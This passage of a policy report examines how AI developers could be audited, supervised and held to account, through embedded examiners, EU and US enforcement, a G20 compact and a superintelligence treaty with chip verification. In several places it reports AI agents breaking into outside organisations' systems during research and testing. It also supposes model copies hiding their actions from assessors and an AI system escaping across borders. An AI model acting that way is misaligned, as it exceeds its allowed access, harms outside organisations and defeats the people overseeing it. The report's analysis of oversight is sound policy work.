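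Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, at least seven months after the hypothetical copies begin work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties of this kind, and the Illinois law was among its targets. The White House is moving faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, which *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes as led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

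An annual audit is a poor fit for a model that may be obsolete within a year. The FRONTIER Act's July version would instead have required the largest developers to keep a permanent verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. This verifier could have examined the research model in June. It would have had up to 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The 5,000 copies would take about 260 million actions in that time, so the verifier would need to be able to phone an official at once and send the full report later.

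Under the same text, verifiers would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As with expert councils, a legislature or an accountable official should decide how much risk to accept.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the problem of pay

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

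Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees may do this work and barred managers from interfering with them.

A licensed verifier is more independent than a Boeing engineer because it has no manager at the company it checks and has other clients, though perhaps not many. There are about five frontier laboratories in the world's main market, and a verifier with two of them as customers would lose half its income by offending one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

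California's November report suggests that the state consider choosing which auditor carries out each evaluation. It also recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

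The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that assignment alone would work. Repeating the measurements may have mattered as much, but tests of a frontier model are much harder to repeat. A second team can put another probe in a chimney, whereas two honest teams may test the same model in different ways and reach different answers. California could still copy the fixed fee and the common fund, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.

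Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and there are few. This shortage is the best argument for having officials do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

Aviation engineers can also estimate how often a part fails from decades of flight records, and regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a new AI model. In the case of the 737 MAX, Boeing employees knew what the software did and could have told the FAA, whereas an AI developer may not understand its own model well enough to give a verifier the crucial fact.

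### Examiners inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared the arrangement to the government examiners who work year-round on the premises of large American banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI reported its own agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding how models work.

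Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, each within a scope agreed with the company, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redaction is reasonable when a report contains a security weakness or the design of a new model. But the number of copies of a model at work, or the fact that they are designing a successor, could also count as confidential. Readers would then learn that the assessors had concerns about the model without learning the most important thing about it. A law could let the company redact the public version and require the assessors to send the full report to an authority.

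For the hypothetical research model, embedded examiners have a clear advantage over every other design because they could watch the copies from the first day, provided their scope includes internal research. However, a company that invited them could also withdraw the invitation. Schiff argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the law should require all AI companies to have independent monitors inside them. The SAFE AI Act would use government employees with a right to be there.

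If government examiners work inside a company, an administration hostile to that company could use them to read its plans and look for a pretext to punish it. A statute could reduce this risk by limiting what examiners may report and to whom, and by letting the company complain to a court.

Bank regulators have partly solved the problem of pay. The main federal regulator of national banks charges banks fees instead of relying on annual grants from Congress, and it can pay its examiners more than most civil servants earn. METR's funding is less secure. It took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, which protected its independence, but donations may not support permanent teams at every laboratory.

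Bank examiners can see a problem and still fail to stop it. In 2010 the regulator responsible for Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales incentives. It did not act effectively, and the scandal over millions of unauthorised customer accounts broke only in 2016. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, when it collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

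METR and the other assessors can also write findings, but nothing in the announced arrangements lets them order a halt. If they discovered that some of the copies were hiding their actions, they would have to persuade the company to act. An examiner who works beside the same engineers for years may also come to share their view of which risks are normal, which is why bank regulators move examiners between banks. AI assessors could rotate too, but with each move they would lose some of their knowledge of a particular laboratory's systems.

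The comparison with banking is weakest once supervision has failed. When an American bank collapses, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take control on a Friday and restore customers' access to their accounts by Monday. It has done this hundreds of times, with trained staff and a fund to pay for it. No agency has staff who could take over a frontier laboratory, secure its model weights and keep a model running for hospitals while they investigated the failure.

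## Enforcement at home and across borders

Registers, shutdown orders and council warnings achieve little unless the authority can find out when a company breaks the rules and make it comply. Both are harder when the company, its servers or copies of its model are in another country.

### How an authority would find out

Incident reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in July, three days before the alert that set off OpenAI's own investigation. An authority therefore needs to hear from victims and customers too. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

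Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but hasn't disclosed. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs immediately put this evidence to current representatives of both companies. But former employees may not know what a company is running now.

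Suppose a company has kept the hypothetical research model off a register, and each of the 40 employees with access to its weights has a 2% chance of reporting this within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If better legal protection doubled each person's chance to 4%, this chance would rise to 80%. The company could respond by telling only ten people, lowering the chance to 34%.

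Regulators can use compute records without relying on anyone to take a personal risk. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence for any data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. About 250 of the chips in the earlier examples would reach that level, and they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which ControlAI would require a licence for training. The rule would therefore cover sites far too small to train a frontier model quickly. Where a developer owns its data centre, customer checks would add little, so the authority would have to rely on hardware records and inspections.

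The penalty for a detected violation also has to be large enough to deter companies. Suppose that hiding the model for six months is worth $500 million to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting six months would then cost the company up to about $46 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of receiving the full fine were greater than one in three.

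### Expertise without powers, and powers without staff

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the best-equipped government testers. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. The American centre, CAISI, has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Leading companies can offer specialists $1 million a year, and at that rate the money would pay for fewer than ten.

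AISI has no power to compel anyone, and *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report, stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Companies choose whether to give it access before a release, and they need not act if its assessment differs from theirs. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reports, controls on internal use and any power to halt a deployment. More money would improve AISI's tests but would not give it the right to run them. The latest Budget provided another £500 million, which also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

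The European Commission can demand documents and access to models, but the unit responsible for evaluating the models had 36 people when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to investigate two companies properly, but it would not be enough to watch every frontier developer continuously.

### Europe's first cases

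The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests on 1 September. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

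News emerged in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the office could open formal cases in December or January. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

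Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act mainly regulates products, and the research model in the Hugging Face attack was not one. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI could reply that the duty applies only to models on the European market. The Commission would have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that also took part. However, the Commission declined to tell reporters which versions were available in the EU.

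If the Commission wins, it can fine the companies and keep their products out of the large European market. This gives it influence over companies that sell there, though they could choose to leave instead. The American government might also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

### State laws and the federal order against them

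American states face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. It called for a bill that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

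An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade Congress to override it, persuade a court to strike it down, or find support in an existing federal statute. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore still stand.

One argument against such laws is that a state may not place too heavy a burden on trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the pork came from other states. That ruling helps California defend a duty to file reports, but it would help less if California ordered a shutdown that cut off customers in Texas. California could limit the order to users in the state, but a company that could not reliably tell them apart from other users might have to turn the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

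Developers reasonably complain that they have to meet several sets of deadlines and definitions. A single federal law would solve this, and Congress could make it at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Overriding the states without passing such a law would leave the federal government with voluntary agreements and improvised powers, like the export rule it used in June.

### Companies that move and models that run abroad

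If a law covers every company that sells in a market, a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. An AI developer that left California for Texas would still have to follow SB 53 if it offered its models to Californians, and the EU applies the same principle to foreign companies. A developer that kept a research model for its own use could escape much more easily, because it could move the work to a country with weaker rules without losing customers.

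The United States can still enforce its rules on many models that run abroad, because American companies control them. Commerce's June letter covered foreign users outside the country, and Anthropic's staff could cut off their access remotely. Britain has less influence of this kind. Its government refused in September to create a "last-resort power" to shut AI down, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The Commons committee's findings partly support that explanation, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

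British ministers' ability to stop a model depends on where it is running. They could have machines near London switched off, but they would need the developer's help to stop a model in Virginia. If British companies are using a model through a foreign service, ministers could order the companies to stop or have network operators block the service, although determined users would find ways around a block.

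Britain's AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July when the model began acting against outsiders. AISI detected the incident and stopped all the relevant activity, according to the AI minister Kanishka Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Britain's own people could act because the model was being run in Britain, although American developers had built it.

An order with limited reach also costs less. In the earlier example, a one-day shutdown was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 1%. If a British order reached only a tenth of the copies, at a tenth of the cost and with a tenth of the chance of averting the harm, the threshold would still be 1%. This assumes that stopping some of the copies helps, and if one surviving copy could do all the damage, the order would achieve nothing. The British argument shows that a national power would be incomplete, but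 that is a weak reason not to have one.

Narayan instead wants countries to strengthen and build defences, as Kamal Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. The UK government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents with AI agents. Defences have the advantage of working against a model from any country. However, Narayan acknowledges that the organisations affected by the summer's incidents had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions.

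### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and this matters more the closer such models are to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models had averaged seven months since 2023. The gap is still some months at the end of 2026.

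At the pace of improvement the UN panel cited, a gap of three to seven months means frontier models can handle tasks about 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as those downloadable models can handle. A government that blocks a dangerous closed model may therefore gain only a few months before anyone can download something similar. Those months could still be valuable if software companies used them to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

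Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, which gives authorities some control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would rent the machines. A government could order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting a particular model. It could not easily find a criminal group with its own small cluster, and smaller versions of the model would need fewer chips.

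The best time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights, and the Commons committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among its ten gaps. A country can require its own developers to test models first, but Britain cannot require this of a Chinese developer. Keeping British companies from using the Chinese model would not stop attackers from using it.

### Plans for the United Nations

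The Millennium Project, an international network that studies the future, has tried to work out what a global regulator of AGI would do. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports a six-week survey from late 2023, in which 229 people answered at least one question. Participants could read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the survey closed. Under the plan they considered, national governments would license AGI systems and a UN agency would certify the licensing procedures. A developer would have to prove that its system was safe before receiving a licence.

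When asked how to design the agency, 70% of participants gave nine or ten out of ten to ensuring that both people and automatic systems could turn off an AGI that broke its rules. Only 29% rated building continuous auditing software into every AGI that highly. One participant warned that an attacker might trigger the off switch and suggested switching off parts of a system instead.

There was much less agreement about who should be in charge:

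| Model of global governance | Rated its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some work with other UN bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
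| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% |

Support for a central UN agency was almost the same as support for AGI that nobody owns, so the survey does not show a consensus for any one plan. The participants came largely through the project's own network and do not represent world opinion. The licensing plan covers only non-military systems, so a government could avoid it by moving its most dangerous project to the defence ministry.

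In 2025 a panel led by Jerome Glenn, who also runs the Millennium Project, took the idea to the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. This is a group of the Assembly's former presidents and cannot make decisions for the UN. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) summarises its four proposals for a General Assembly session devoted to AGI:

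- an observatory to track progress and warn governments early;
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a framework convention, with stricter rules for more dangerous systems and limits that nobody may cross;
- a study of whether to create a UN agency, perhaps similar to the one for nuclear energy.

The UN's scientific panel on AI now does part of the observatory's job. The convention would be far more ambitious, and it would bind only the countries that ratified it. The United States voted against a panel that only summarises research, so it is unlikely to join the convention soon. A weak convention can still lead to stronger rules. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemicals, but governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

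### The Manchester Compact

The British government now wants to start with principles. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what countries would agree to. People would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. Countries would also try to keep AI from people who would misuse it. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

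The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover the governments that matter most. But the G20 has no inspectors or courts and normally works by consensus. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. The compact as announced has no compute limits, deadlines or penalties, so a government could endorse it and change very little.

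The compact would be most useful if it produced a common form and deadline for incident reports. A Japanese company attacked by an American AI agent would then know whom to call, and the American authority would have to reply. Governments would also learn of incidents sooner. But the compact would not let Britain stop a foreign model, which was the British government's objection to a national switch.

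### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, would go much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. MAGIC would have let one laboratory continue above its limit, but this treaty makes no such exception.

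No group could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could make models more capable without using more compute. People could keep using existing models.

Supporters often compare such treaties to nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

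| Step | Nuclear inspection | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Plutonium, uranium and other nuclear material | Advanced chips and training operations |
| How much matters | 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb | More than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, or 10²⁴ operations |
| Who inspects | The IAEA | The coalition, while the US and China also make their own checks |
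| How they look for cheating | Seals, cameras, dust samples and short-notice visits | Sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections |
| What follows a breach | The IAEA's board reports the country to the UN Security Council | Political pressure, which could include sanctions |

Inspectors start with a country's own declaration and compare it with what they find. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors had exposed the problem early, but governments failed to stop it.

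The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak model for an AI treaty because it does not require the United States or China to accept the inspections it imposes on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to inspect those two first. A closer precedent is New START, which let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Challenge inspections also have a poor record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member request an inspection of another, but none did so in its first 25 years.

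### What chips can reveal

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records and measure how much electricity they use. They can also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within ten milliseconds, round trip, cannot be more than 1,000 km away. The chip needs a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. A slow answer proves little, because the network might be busy.

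None of this shows what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could distinguish training from inference, but the coalition would still have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Even reliably distinguishing the two would not be enough, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference. The hypothetical company's 40,000 chips would all be running inference while 5,000 copies of its model designed a successor. Inspectors would have to read the copies' work to know that it was forbidden research.

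Small hidden clusters are another difficulty. At the speed used in earlier examples, 16 chips would perform 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A government could secretly connect 100 such clusters and reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if the connections added no delay, though in practice they would. Each cluster would use only about 20 kilowatts, so electricity records would hardly help to find it. The 16 chips in a cluster also have enough memory together to run an existing open-weight model with a trillion weights.

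Inspectors would also begin without a complete list of chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China the year before. An American location check would also miss the chips China makes itself. Chip-based verification could probably detect a large new data centre today, but it could not yet assure either government that the other had stopped all dangerous research.

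### Would the United States and China agree?

The best argument for expecting the United States and China to agree is that neither benefits from winning a race to build something it cannot control. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987, while they were still rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. A joint halt would therefore be safer than a unilateral one, and the two countries have enough influence to bring in most others.

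Both governments would have to give up a great deal. The United States would lose its lead, while China might suspect that the limits were meant to keep it in second place. Each would have to let the other's inspectors into data centres that may also do military work. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The proposed limit is lower than that, so companies in both countries would have to stop building models like those they already sell.

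Political support for enforcement looks weak. When the leaders of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump and the Chinese authorities both dismissed their fears as scaremongering (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A serious accident might create that will, but it could also make each government more determined to control the technology first.

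A narrower agreement would be easier to accept. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that could start a war. The United States and China could promise to notify each other immediately when an AI system escapes and reaches the other country's networks. Neither would have to admit inspectors or stop training models, and each would have a reason to report quickly, because the other might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.
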